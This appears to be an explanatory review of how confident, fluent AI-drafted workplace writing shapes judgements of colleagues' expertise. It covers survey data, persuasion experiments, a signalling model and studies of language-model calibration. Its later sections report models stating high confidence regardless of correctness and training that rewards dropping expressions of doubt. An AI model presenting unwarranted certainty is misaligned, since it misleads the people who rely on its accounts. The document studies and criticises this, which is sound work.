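# Confident AI-written text and how people judge expertise at work

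## What readers judge when a colleague sends text written with AI

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in response to written requests. Office workers use them to draft and rewrite emails, memos and reports, which they then send under their own names. The text usually reads well and sounds confident, whether or not it is correct. Readers have long taken both qualities as signs that a writer knows the subject, so AI-assisted writing at work affects how people judge a claim, the colleague who makes it and the colleague who disputes it.

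### A memo about backups

In an invented example, a company keeps its customer orders in a database. A standby server at a second site copies every change within seconds, and a contractor saves a full copy each night and keeps it for thirty days. The company's purchasing officer, who has no training in databases, has to cut costs. He pastes the backup invoices into a language model and asks for savings. He gets back two pages that have headings and a cost table and correctly use the term "recovery point objective" (the most data, measured in time, that a firm can accept losing). He sends the pages to the operations manager under his own name. They include this sentence: "Because the standby server maintains a complete real-time copy, the nightly backups are redundant and can be discontinued with no added risk."

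That is wrong. A standby server protects the company if the main server breaks, but not against a bad change, because it copies the change too. If an employee deletes the order table at two in the afternoon, the standby loses the table a few seconds later, and only last night's backup can restore it.

The company's database administrator knows this and has to object. Her reply takes several paragraphs because she must first explain what the standby is for, and then why a perfect copy doesn't help. She also manages the backup contract, and the manager knows this.

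### Three separate judgements

The manager has to decide whether the nightly backups really are redundant, whether the purchasing officer knows about databases, and whether the administrator is right or merely obstructive. The manager may be tempted to answer one of these questions and assume the answer settles the other two.

Whether the backups are redundant doesn't depend on who wrote the memo. The manager could ask for a test, in which someone deletes a table on a practice system and checks whether the standby still has it. That would take perhaps an hour. But a manager who found the memo convincing would have little reason to ask, and many workplace claims, such as a sales forecast or a reading of a contract, can't be tested so quickly.

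A manager who concludes from the memo that the purchasing officer understands databases may consult him on the next database question, or put him on the team that chooses a new system. This judgement can be wrong even when the manager judges the memo's claim correctly. Had every sentence in the memo been true, the officer would still have known nothing about databases, while a real expert in a hurry might have made the same mistake. The manager would learn more about the officer by asking him a question in conversation, such as what happens if someone deletes a table, than by rereading the memo. However, using a language model well is also a skill. If the officer had shown the draft to the administrator before sending it, he would have displayed good judgement without any knowledge of databases.

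The manager's beliefs about the purchasing officer also affect how the administrator's reply looks. If the manager believes that the officer knows the subject, the reply looks like one side of a dispute between two informed colleagues, in which the administrator has a contract to protect. If the manager knows that a language model supplied the sentence and that nobody with database training read it, the same reply looks like a routine correction. A manager who misjudges the sender can therefore misjudge the person who objects. "Right" and "obstructive" are also poor options to choose between, since the administrator may be right and also want to keep her contract.

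Studies of these questions tend to examine only one judgement. For example, an experiment in which people answer quiz questions with an AI's advice gives evidence about whether readers believe claims, but it includes no colleague whose expertise they could overrate and nobody who objects.

### Terms

*Expressed confidence* is how sure a text sounds, regardless of what the writer or the model has grounds to believe. For example, "with no added risk" expresses complete confidence, while "probably redundant, but ask whoever runs the database" would express much less.

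*Fluency* is how easily a text reads, which depends on its grammar, structure and professional vocabulary. In the memo, the headings, the cost table and the term "recovery point objective" all contribute. Fluency and expressed confidence often occur together, but a well-organised memo can still be full of doubt, and a clumsy one-line email ("backups are pointless, kill them") can express complete certainty.

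*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. About 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated source makes with 80% confidence are true. Suppose a memo states twenty factual claims as certain, and seventeen of them are true. Its accuracy is 85%, so it is overconfident by fifteen percentage points. Language models are often overconfident.

*Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often score it by taking one true claim and one false claim at random and asking how often the true one carries the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect record gives 1. Because all twenty claims in the memo sound equally certain, every pair is a tie and the memo scores 0.5. If the purchasing officer rewrote each claim to read "85% sure", calibration would become perfect but discrimination would stay at 0.5. The manager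 would learn that about three of the twenty claims are false, but not which three to check. Readers' discrimination can be scored the same way, and a manager who trusted each of the seventeen true claims more than any of the three false ones would score 1.

*Overreliance* is accepting an AI answer when it is wrong. If the company cancels the backups, the purchasing officer overrelied on AI by passing the sentence on, and the manager did so by acting on it, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved. Accepting one of the memo's true claims would not be overreliance, even if nobody had checked it.

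A *signal* is something readers can observe and use to infer something they cannot. The manager cannot directly observe what the purchasing officer knows, but can read the memo. How much the manager can infer from the memo depends on how easily someone without that knowledge could have produced it.

### How much workplace text people write with AI

In May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or other media on request) for their jobs, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The figures come from an online survey of about 5,000 adults per wave, weighted to match the US government's labour survey. Respondents name their occupation and see the ten tasks that a government database ranks as most important to it. They tick the tasks they perform, and then the ones for which they regularly use generative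 AI. Among workers who prepare research reports, 60.7% used it for that task, averaged over four waves from August 2025 to May 2026.

Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound, because people may not count the writing suggestions that appear in ordinary office software. The 60.7% figure also doesn't measure how much of each report the AI wrote.

The polling firm Gallup asked about writing more directly. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 52% of US workers used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, and that 51% of those users used it for writing and editing. That is about 27% of all US workers.

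Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that the 1,106 employed adults in a July 2026 survey used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. The survey's ten tasks included record-keeping and data analysis as well as reading documents, so the figure is not specific to prose. Still, it suggests that the purchasing officer's light editing is fairly ordinary.

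All these numbers depend on what people notice and are willing to report, but researchers can also look for traces of AI in the text. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used a statistical method that estimates the AI-assisted share of a whole body of text. In 537,413 corporate press releases, the share reached about 24% on one distribution service and about 16% on another, in data running to September 2024. The same method gave 2–3% for releases from before ChatGPT, which indicates its false alarm rate.

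False alarms and misses both distort a raw count, but a researcher who knows their rates can correct for them. Let *p* be the true share of AI text, *s* the share of AI text that a detector catches, and *f* the share of human text that it wrongly flags. Then:

flagged share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and so

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If a detector catches 90% of AI text, wrongly flags 2% of human text and flags 24% of a collection, the true share of AI text is (0.24 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 25%. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version of this correction in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimated the detection rate from texts of known origin, used web pages collected before 2022 to inform the false-flag rate, and let the error rates vary with factors such as language. They estimated that about 24% of web pages contained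 AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That figure covers the public web, and much of the text there was not written at work.

Rates of detectable AI text vary widely between kinds of document. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports it in only 105 of 32,516 financial analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024, about 0.3%, when the rate for press releases was already above 15%. Part of that gap may come from the tools, since the analysts' figure comes from Pangram, a commercial detector, rather than the method Liang and colleagues used for press releases. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram on public documents from four US government sources and found that it flagged an average of 5% of the text in 2026, up from almost none in 2021. The 2026 rate was 10% for a US Army journal and zero for White House science policy releases.

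None of these collections includes internal memos or emails, which rarely leave the company. The surveys are the closest available measure for a document like the backup memo.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

If experts and novices can both produce the backup memo in ten minutes, and the manager knows this, then the manager should learn nothing from the memo about the sender's knowledge. That follows from the assumptions, but we can't learn from theory whether real managers know that novices can do this too, or whether they act on it when they do.

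Experiments can show cause. A researcher could send the backup memo to two hundred managers, with hedged wording in a randomly chosen half of the copies, and count the approvals in each group. A difference too large to be chance would have to come from the wording. It would still be uncertain whether the effect would be as large in a real office, where the manager has known the purchasing officer for years and will be responsible if the database is lost.

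Effects sometimes shrink outside the laboratory. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment inside firms with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. Among regular Word users, those with Copilot finished documents faster, but the gain was far smaller than Noy and Zhang had found in a 2023 laboratory study, and the data were also consistent with no effect. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, reports a 12% gain for workers who used the tool. The effect of being given a tool can differ from the effect of using it, which is one reason to check what a headline percentage refers to.

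Field data are the records that ordinary work leaves behind, such as hiring decisions, chat logs and published documents. The stakes are real and the samples can be huge. But nobody assigned the AI at random, so people who use it may differ from people who don't in ways that also affect the outcome. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified users' conversations by topic and found that writing dominates work-related use. According to a summary by United Nations University, writing accounts for about 40% of work messages, and two-thirds of writing requests are for changes to text the user supplied. But Bick and colleagues compared such logs with their survey and found that the classification had put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under editing documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. The classifier usually has only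 the conversation to go on, not the person's job, so it can file both a lawyer drafting a contract and an analyst finishing a report under "editing". Logs also contain nothing about people who never use the tool, or about whoever reads the result.

Surveys can show how common an experience is and what people think of it, but they are weaker evidence about causes. In the Gallup survey, 45% of employees who used AI for one or two purposes reported a productivity gain, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. Kemp cautions that employees who already see value in AI may look for more uses. Surveys about colleagues are also hard to interpret because workers who report receiving an AI-written memo are often guessing, and those who already think little of the sender may be quicker to guess that AI wrote it.

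Case reports show that something can happen, and often the order of events. They can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to ask about in a questionnaire. They cannot show how often it happens, because cases that ended badly are much more likely to be published than those a colleague caught early. They also tend to come from one participant. The administrator and the purchasing officer would probably give different accounts of the backup memo, and an outsider would usually hear only one.

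## When polished writing shows expertise and when it stops doing so

The manager who receives the backup memo has to judge the purchasing officer's knowledge by how confident and well written the memo sounds. Psychologists tested both cues before language models could write a memo, in experiments where participants had no reason to doubt that the words were the speaker's own. Economists have a separate explanation of why good writing should reveal something about the writer, and it can be extended to AI.

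### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

People tend to take a speaker's confidence as evidence of knowledge, a rule of thumb psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments with college students. Each student evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. The advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed and, in the third experiment, how many of their judgments the students thought were right.

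The habit is often sensible because people who know more tend to sound surer, although the link can be weak. According to *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, trusting confident people may be justified when everyone shares a goal, as on a hiring committee, but it exposes people to anyone who fakes confidence. The backup memo fits neither case well. The purchasing officer and the manager both want the company to do well, and he isn't trying to mislead anyone. But the words "with no added risk" came from a language model, and he had no knowledge of his own to check them against.

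People can convey confidence about as well in a memo as in a meeting. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* describes an experiment in which the confidence heuristic worked similarly face to face and through a computer, which suggests that people express confidence mainly through words rather than tone or gesture. Whoever suggested an answer first tended to persuade their partner, whether their evidence was strong or weak. The person with stronger evidence went first on almost three times as many trials, so speed was a fairly good cue in that experiment to who had the stronger evidence. It is probably a worse one in an office where anybody can use AI to produce two pages in a minute.

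Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found, however, that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain. A reflective manager might find "no added risk" suspicious, at least if they realised that backups involve uncertainty.

### When a confident person turns out to be wrong

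Confidence can also make people less credible when they get something wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) ran two experiments on courtroom testimony, reported in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*. Jarrett (2007) summarises the designs in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript in which the key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain. In half the versions, the witness was wrong about when a thief had left the victim's room. The students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony didn't contain this error, but less credible when it did.

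In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They believed the confident witness more at first, but found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. These mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, so participants seem to have treated them as evidence of how far to trust each witness's confidence in general. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney similarly conclude from two further experiments with opposing witnesses that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about a person's calibration, and then rely on that evidence.

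These results seem to conflict with those of Price and Stone, whose students went on preferring an overconfident adviser. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the difference lay in how easily participants could check. They had people estimate strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with prizes that depended on accuracy. Participants made an estimate, received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure and unconfident ones 30% sure. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers were right every time and inaccurate ones wrong every time. Sah and colleagues measured persuasion as the share of the distance to the advice that a participant moved:

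persuasion = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

In their first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of these five photographs. They then saw five more, for which every adviser gave correct advice without saying how confident they were. How persuasive the advisers were depended mainly on their accuracy. On a five-point credibility scale, confidence raised the rating of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered that of inaccurate ones from 2.84 to 2.23.

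In the second study, with 377 people, one group got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, and its results resembled those of the first study. Another group got no feedback. Its members moved 93% of the way towards confident advice and 60% of the way towards unconfident advice, whether or not the advice was right. They rated a confident, accurate adviser about 3.5, compared with 4.4 from people who had seen the adviser's record. But the two groups moved about equally far towards that adviser's estimates, so people may act on untested confidence even when they say they are wary of it.

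A third group could buy feedback before each photograph for one lottery ticket, and a perfect estimate earned two tickets. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers were about twice as persuasive as unconfident ones (83% against 42%). Confidence made no difference among those who did buy it, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with.

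An office is usually closer to the conditions without free feedback. Even the test on a practice system would take an hour, and the memo's tone makes the manager less likely to ask for it. Without the test, feedback comes only when an employee deletes a table from the real database. If that doesn't happen for three years, the memo will look right until then, and the manager may already have consulted the purchasing officer on several other databases.

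Guessing a stranger's weight is very different from office work, and most of the participants were students. Their advisers gave percentages, which are easier to compare with a record than a phrase like "with no added risk". Managers also know their colleagues and may have seen them be wrong before.

### Easy reading and judgements of the author

Many writers are mistaken about how fluency affects readers. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2005) asked 110 Stanford undergraduates whether they had ever used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent, and 86% said they had. He then ran five experiments to test whether this works.

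In the first experiment, 71 students read an excerpt from an application to graduate school, decided whether to admit the applicant, and stated how confident they were. Oppenheimer combined the two answers into a score from −7 (certain rejection) to +7 (certain admission). The original excerpts averaged 0.67. When he replaced every third noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a word processor's thesaurus, the average was −0.17, and when he replaced all such words, it was −2.1. The replacements lowered the scores of good and bad essays alike.

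Automatic replacement can produce clumsy sentences, which might explain the result. Oppenheimer therefore reversed the procedure, taking the one of 25 sociology dissertation abstracts with the most long words and replacing those words with shorter ones. The 85 students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 after reading the simplified version and 4.26 after the original. If mechanical editing had caused the earlier result, the simplified version should have been rated lower too.

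Another experiment compared two translations of the same paragraph by the philosopher René Descartes. Students who knew that Descartes was the author rated his intelligence at 6.5 after reading the simpler translation and 5.6 after the harder one. Students who thought the author was anonymous gave ratings of 4.7 and 4.0. The name made about twice as much difference as the wording. This is relevant in an office, where readers nearly always know who sent a memo.

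Oppenheimer also made texts harder to read without changing their wording. An ugly italic font lowered the author's rated intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04, but when he printed an essay with low toner, the rating rose from 4.0 to 5.0. His explanation is that everyone recognises low toner and knows it isn't the author's fault, so readers try to correct for it and overcorrect. In earlier experiments, he had found that people also overcorrect when something comes to mind too easily. People normally judge a surname to be common if it feels familiar, but when the familiarity had an obvious cause, such as a famous person with that name, they tended to rate the name as rarer than they otherwise would. Readers who know that AI made a memo smooth might overcorrect in the same way, and judge its author to be less able than if the memo had been clumsier.

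All of this evidence comes from small samples of students at one university (27 in the toner experiment), and some of the differences are statistically significant only under a lenient one-tailed test. Oppenheimer also notes that experts find their own jargon easy to read and may take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider. For the backup memo, the experiments suggest that the clear headings and clean sentences helped the purchasing officer's standing with the manager. It is less clear that the term "recovery point objective" helped, since the manager may have found it hard to read.

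Oppenheimer cites other research that found that students who used more long words in class assignments had better exam grades and admission-test scores. Long words were therefore some indication of ability, even though readers in his own experiments marked authors down for using them. Just as readers can ignore an informative cue, they can keep relying on one after it stops being informative.

### Costly signals

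*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) starts from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 idea that a signal is credible when people who lack the quality it indicates find it harder to produce. Economists call this a *costly signal*, though its credibility depends on how much harder it is for some people to produce than for others.

Suppose a good memo on backups takes a database expert two hours and a novice twenty, most of them spent learning about databases. Suppose also that either of them would work up to about eight hours for a reputation for knowing databases. The expert will write the memo and the novice won't, so a manager who receives one can infer that its author is an expert. That would still be true if a better word processor halved both times, because the novice would still need ten hours. But if a language model cuts both times to ten minutes, both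 of them will write the memo, and the manager can no longer tell from it whether its author is an expert.

In practice, polished writing was never this reliable a sign of expertise. An expert may write badly on a given day, a novice may write well by luck, and some people get more out of a language model than others. Cowgill and colleagues allow for this in a mathematical model in which a sender writes a pitch, such as a cover letter, and a reader uses it to estimate the sender's expertise.

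### The screening model, term by term

The quality of the pitch is a sum of four terms:

signal = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

*Effort* is the work the sender puts into the pitch. Each extra unit is harder for the sender than the last. The sender's reward is a fixed share of the reader's estimate of the sender's expertise.

*Expertise* is what the reader wants to know. It raises the signal because experts find it easier to write a good pitch.

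*AI boost* is how much AI improves a given sender's pitch. It is zero when nobody has AI. The reader knows the average boost but not any one sender's.

*Noise* is everything else, such as luck or a bad day.

Effort doesn't mislead the reader. Senders add effort until one more unit would no longer be worth it to them. That point depends on the sender's share and on the *weight* the reader gives the signal, which is how much the reader's estimate rises when the signal rises by one unit. Neither depends on the sender's expertise, so everyone puts in the same effort, and the reader can work out how much and subtract it. Senders still can't skip the effort, because the reader subtracts the same amount whether or not they made it.

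The accuracy of the reader's estimates then depends on how closely the signal follows expertise. Let *r* be the correlation between the two. Cowgill and colleagues prove that

average error = (1 − *r*²) × variance of expertise

The error here is the squared difference between estimated and true expertise, averaged over all senders. If the variance of expertise is 1, an error of 1 means the reader's estimates are no more accurate than guessing that everyone is average. An error of 0 means every estimate is exact.

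Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the signal (after the reader subtracts effort) has a variance of 2, and half of it comes from expertise. So *r*² is 0.5 and the average error is 0.50.

Now let everyone have AI, and let the boost have a variance of 2. The result depends on the covariance between boost and expertise, *c*, which measures whether experts gain more from AI than novices do. With these numbers it has a simple meaning: for each extra unit of expertise, a sender gets on average *c* extra units of boost. The covariance between signal and expertise is then 1 + *c*, and the variance of the signal is 1 + 2 + 1 + 2*c*. This gives

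*r*² = (1 + *c*)² / (4 + 2*c*)

weight = (1 + *c*) / (4 + 2*c*)

| Case | *c* | *r*² | Weight on the signal | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI helps novices more | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Boost unrelated to expertise | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| AI helps experts more | +1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The error rises even when the boost is unrelated to expertise, because the boost varies between senders and adds noise that the reader can't separate from expertise. If every sender got the same boost, the reader could subtract it and the error would stay at 0.50.

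Polish does the most damage when it substitutes for knowledge. At *c* = −1, on average, each unit of missing expertise brings one extra unit of boost, so novices' pitches are as good as experts'. The error is then 1, and the reader learns nothing about expertise from the pitch. This case corresponds to the ten-minute memo. It could happen if there were a limit to how good a memo can look, because experts would already be near the limit and novices would have more room to improve.

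AI starts to help readers once *c* exceeds about 0.62, because the gap between experts' pitches and other people's is then large enough to outweigh the extra variation. Cowgill and colleagues give an informal example from art. Cleo Abram, a science communicator with no art training, and a professional artist each made pictures with and without an image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results without knowing who had made them. The tool improved both sets of pictures but helped the artist much more, because the artist could ask for specific techniques and refer to art history. Expertise could help in a similar way with databases. An administrator using a language model to write about backups would know to ask what happens when someone deletes a table, which the purchasing officer didn't.

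In principle, AI could also help readers by making experts' pitches so much worse that a bad pitch became a sign of expertise. That can't happen with the variances used here, because the covariance would have to be below about −1.62, and the lowest possible value is about −1.41. Cowgill and colleagues also consider it unlikely in practice. In their hiring and investment experiments, the overall covariance was slightly negative, in the range where AI makes readers less accurate.

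The table also shows that AI can do harm without making everyone's writing alike. At *c* = −0.5, the variance of the signal rises from 2 to 3, so pitches differ more than they did before AI, yet the error nearly doubles. A reader can also learn more from polished writing while giving it less weight. At *c* = +1, the weight falls from 0.50 before AI to 0.33, but the reader makes smaller errors because the signals are much more spread out.

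Senders' effort is proportional to the weight, so it halves when the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.25. With other variances, both can rise.

### A reader who doesn't know about the AI

The reader in the model forms each estimate as follows:

estimate = average expertise + weight × (signal − expected signal)

Suppose average expertise is zero, effort doesn't matter, and AI boosts the signal by 2 on average, regardless of expertise. A sender with average expertise and an average boost then produces a signal of 2. A reader who knows about AI expects an average signal of 2 and correctly concludes that the sender has average expertise.

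A reader who doesn't know that senders use AI still expects a signal of 0 and gives it the old weight of one half. This reader estimates the sender's expertise as 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1, which is one standard deviation too high. An average colleague therefore seems more expert than about 84% of colleagues.

This reader's average error is 2.0, compared with 0.75 for the reader who knows about AI and 1.0 for someone who never reads the pitches and guesses that everyone is average. Learning that pitches have improved by 2 corrects only part of the problem. A reader who subtracts the 2 but gives differences between pitches the same weight as before has an average error of 1.0, which is no better than not reading them. To gain anything from the pitches, the reader must also give those differences less weight.

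Even a fully informed reader will misjudge individuals. Suppose the purchasing officer's expertise is one unit below average and AI gives him a boost of 2, while the database administrator is one unit above average and writes without AI. If neither has good or bad luck, both produce a signal of 1. The unaware reader estimates both at +0.5, which is too high for him and too low for her. The informed reader estimates both at −0.25, so she seems slightly below average because she did her own writing. If the reader knew she had written without AI, the estimate for her would be +0.5. She therefore has a reason to tell people, provided they believe her.

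### Why the model predicts discounting and not lasting deception

In this model, readers know that AI is available, how much it helps on average, and how much that help varies, and they use this information perfectly. When AI improves pitches, readers infer correspondingly less expertise from a pitch of a given quality, so senders can't raise their average reputation. The harm is that readers make larger errors about individuals. In the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, readers knew which pitches had AI help. They rated those pitches higher but didn't judge the senders to be any more expert.

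The deceived reader in the previous example doesn't fit the model's assumption that everyone knows about AI. Cowgill and colleagues concede that this assumption may describe recent years badly, since some readers may not realise that senders use the technology. They also consider a version where senders use AI to varying degrees and the reader can't see who used it. The reader's estimate takes much the same form as before, so the model still holds when one colleague uses AI secretly, as long as readers have a good idea of how much AI people use overall.

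By late 2026, nearly all managers must know that colleagues write with AI, but that doesn't tell them how large a boost it gives on average. To learn that, a manager would have to compare many memos with what their writers turned out to know. Sah and colleagues found that people were less willing to pay for this kind of feedback when an adviser sounded sure. Some managers may therefore correct too little for the boost. Others may correct too much, as Oppenheimer's readers did with the faint printing. The model leaves out both mistakes, so its prediction that readers discount accurately might describe them after long experience, but may be a poor guide to how they judge a particular memo today.

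The model also assumes that the reader cares only about the sender's own expertise, whereas an employer may value skill with AI too. The sender and reader meet only once in the model, but Cowgill and colleagues note that an employer disappointed with someone's work can respond later, which might discourage people from faking expertise. That threat would be weak for the purchasing officer, whose job doesn't involve databases, unless the manager believed the memo enough to give him some database work.

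## How sure language models sound compared with how often they are right

Language models usually sound sure whether or not they are right, and it often doesn't help much to ask them how confident they are. So when a model writes "with no added risk", a manager who knows nothing about the person who sent the text usually can't trust those words to mean that the risk is low.

### Probability, stated confidence and tone

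A language model writes text in small pieces called *tokens*, many of them about as long as a short word. Before writing each one, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a question has four options labelled A to D, a researcher can read the probability the model assigns to each letter.

*Stated confidence* is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly sure". The model generates these words the same way as any others, so they may not match the probability it assigned to the answer. The review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) similarly distinguishes confidence a model puts into words from uncertainty an observer infers from the model.

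Tone is how sure the model's ordinary prose sounds when nobody has asked about confidence. A model's tone, the probability it assigns to an answer, and the confidence it states when asked can all differ for a single claim. For example, a model might assign a probability of 60% to "yes" when someone asks whether the standby server makes the backups redundant, write "90%" when asked how sure it is, and write "with no added risk" in a memo, which is all the purchasing officer sees.

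Many commercial services don't show the probabilities a language model assigns to its words, and a reader who could see them would struggle to use them. When several words express the same idea, such as "redundant", "unnecessary" and "superfluous", the probability of that idea is divided among them. A low probability for one of them may only mean that there were several ways to say it.

Token probabilities are easier to interpret in multiple-choice exams, where they tend to be more informative than a model's stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares the two on 2,487 questions in the style of US medical exams. Every model consistently stated a confidence above 80%, whether its answer was right or wrong. Token probabilities were also high, but were significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer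 was right.

A model's stated confidence can do little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study that used a Chinese nursing exam, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 8 or higher to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Keeping only the high-confidence answers would have raised accuracy from 70% to 71%.

### Why models rarely express doubt

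Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied the wording of nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. They used 284 multiple-choice questions and 49 different instructions. When they asked only the question, about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When the instructions asked for a certainty level, far more answers did, but most of the models expressed certainty more often than doubt.

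When researchers asked language models to express certainty or doubt, an average of 47% of the certain answers were wrong, compared with 68% of the doubtful ones. Random guessing would have been wrong 75% of the time, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy. The models' usual answers had no such wording and gave readers even less information about accuracy. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements about as often as on confident ones.

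Training seems to be part of the explanation. Developers first train a model to predict text. Later, they ask human raters to choose the better of two responses, and use these choices to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which responses raters will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. Zhou and colleagues found that, in two families of models, versions from before this last stage expressed doubt more often than certainty, while versions from after it did the opposite.

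They also tested a public reward model directly, giving it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Because the replies stopped before naming a city, the scores couldn't depend on whether the answer was right. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those that expressed certainty 0.82, and those that expressed doubt −1.86.

The human ratings behind that reward model showed a much weaker pattern. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters marked down doubt without rewarding phrases like "I'm 100% certain", so a model trained on their choices would learn to state things plainly.

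Raters who rejected hedged answers may partly have been rejecting bad content, since hedged answers were wrong more often than confident ones in Zhou and colleagues' test. But the reward model penalised wording that expressed doubt even when there was no content to judge. A language model trained on such scores can raise them by dropping the hedges, without becoming more accurate.

The 47% figure describes models that developers replaced long ago. The bias in reward models may have lasted longer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites research from 2025 in which reward models often favoured confident responses whether or not they were correct.

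Accuracy tests can also discourage models from admitting doubt. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. If the test instead deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, and a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that grading without a penalty encourages developers to build models that attempt every question.

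### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how much the later stages of training affect calibration in six models whose developers had published versions from before and after those stages. They sorted each version's answers into ten bands by the probability the model assigned, then compared the average probability in each band with the share of answers that were right. Finally, they averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

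Across the six models, later training and the chat format raised accuracy from about 68% to 73%, but also raised the average calibration error from about 6 points to 22. Most of the increase in error came from the training, since it appeared even without the chat format. Later training can therefore distort a model's probabilities as well as its wording.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether it matters who appears to have given an answer. They showed each model a question and one of its four answer options, either as part of the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They tried all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

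The effect varied a lot. It was only about two points for the larger of two Llama models when the model stated its confidence, but over 35 for one Qwen model. Presenting a model's answer as the user's also improved calibration. This suggests that the purchasing officer could check the sentence about backups better by pasting it into a new conversation as somebody else's claim than by asking "Are you sure?" in the old one. However, the experiment used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, so the results may not apply to his case.

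There is also some doubt about what a model's stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. Kumaran later showed each model its answer again and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Kumaran could then compare how well the earlier confidence predicted whether the answer was right with how well it predicted whether the model would commit to the answer by giving it to the user.

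In four models that answered without working through the problem first, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with discrimination scores of 0.51 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. It usually predicted commitment better than correctness, by a median of 0.13 when models expressed confidence in words and 0.20 when they gave numbers. Token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness and predicted commitment about equally well. On one test, over 98% of one model's confidence ratings were 100.

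This pattern could arise simply because a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence. Its confidence would then predict its choices very well, even if it were only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore statistically removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right. In four models that work through problems before answering, stated confidence also predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness. For the purchasing officer, a reply of "95% sure" would be better evidence that the model would repeat its claim about the backups than that the claim was true.

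Researchers have begun to look inside models for the source of inflated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took questions that two small models had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer in the transcript with the right one, and asked for confidence again. They focused on cases where confidence fell sharply, meaning that the model had reported more confidence in its wrong answer than in the right one. They then traced which parts of the model accounted for the difference.

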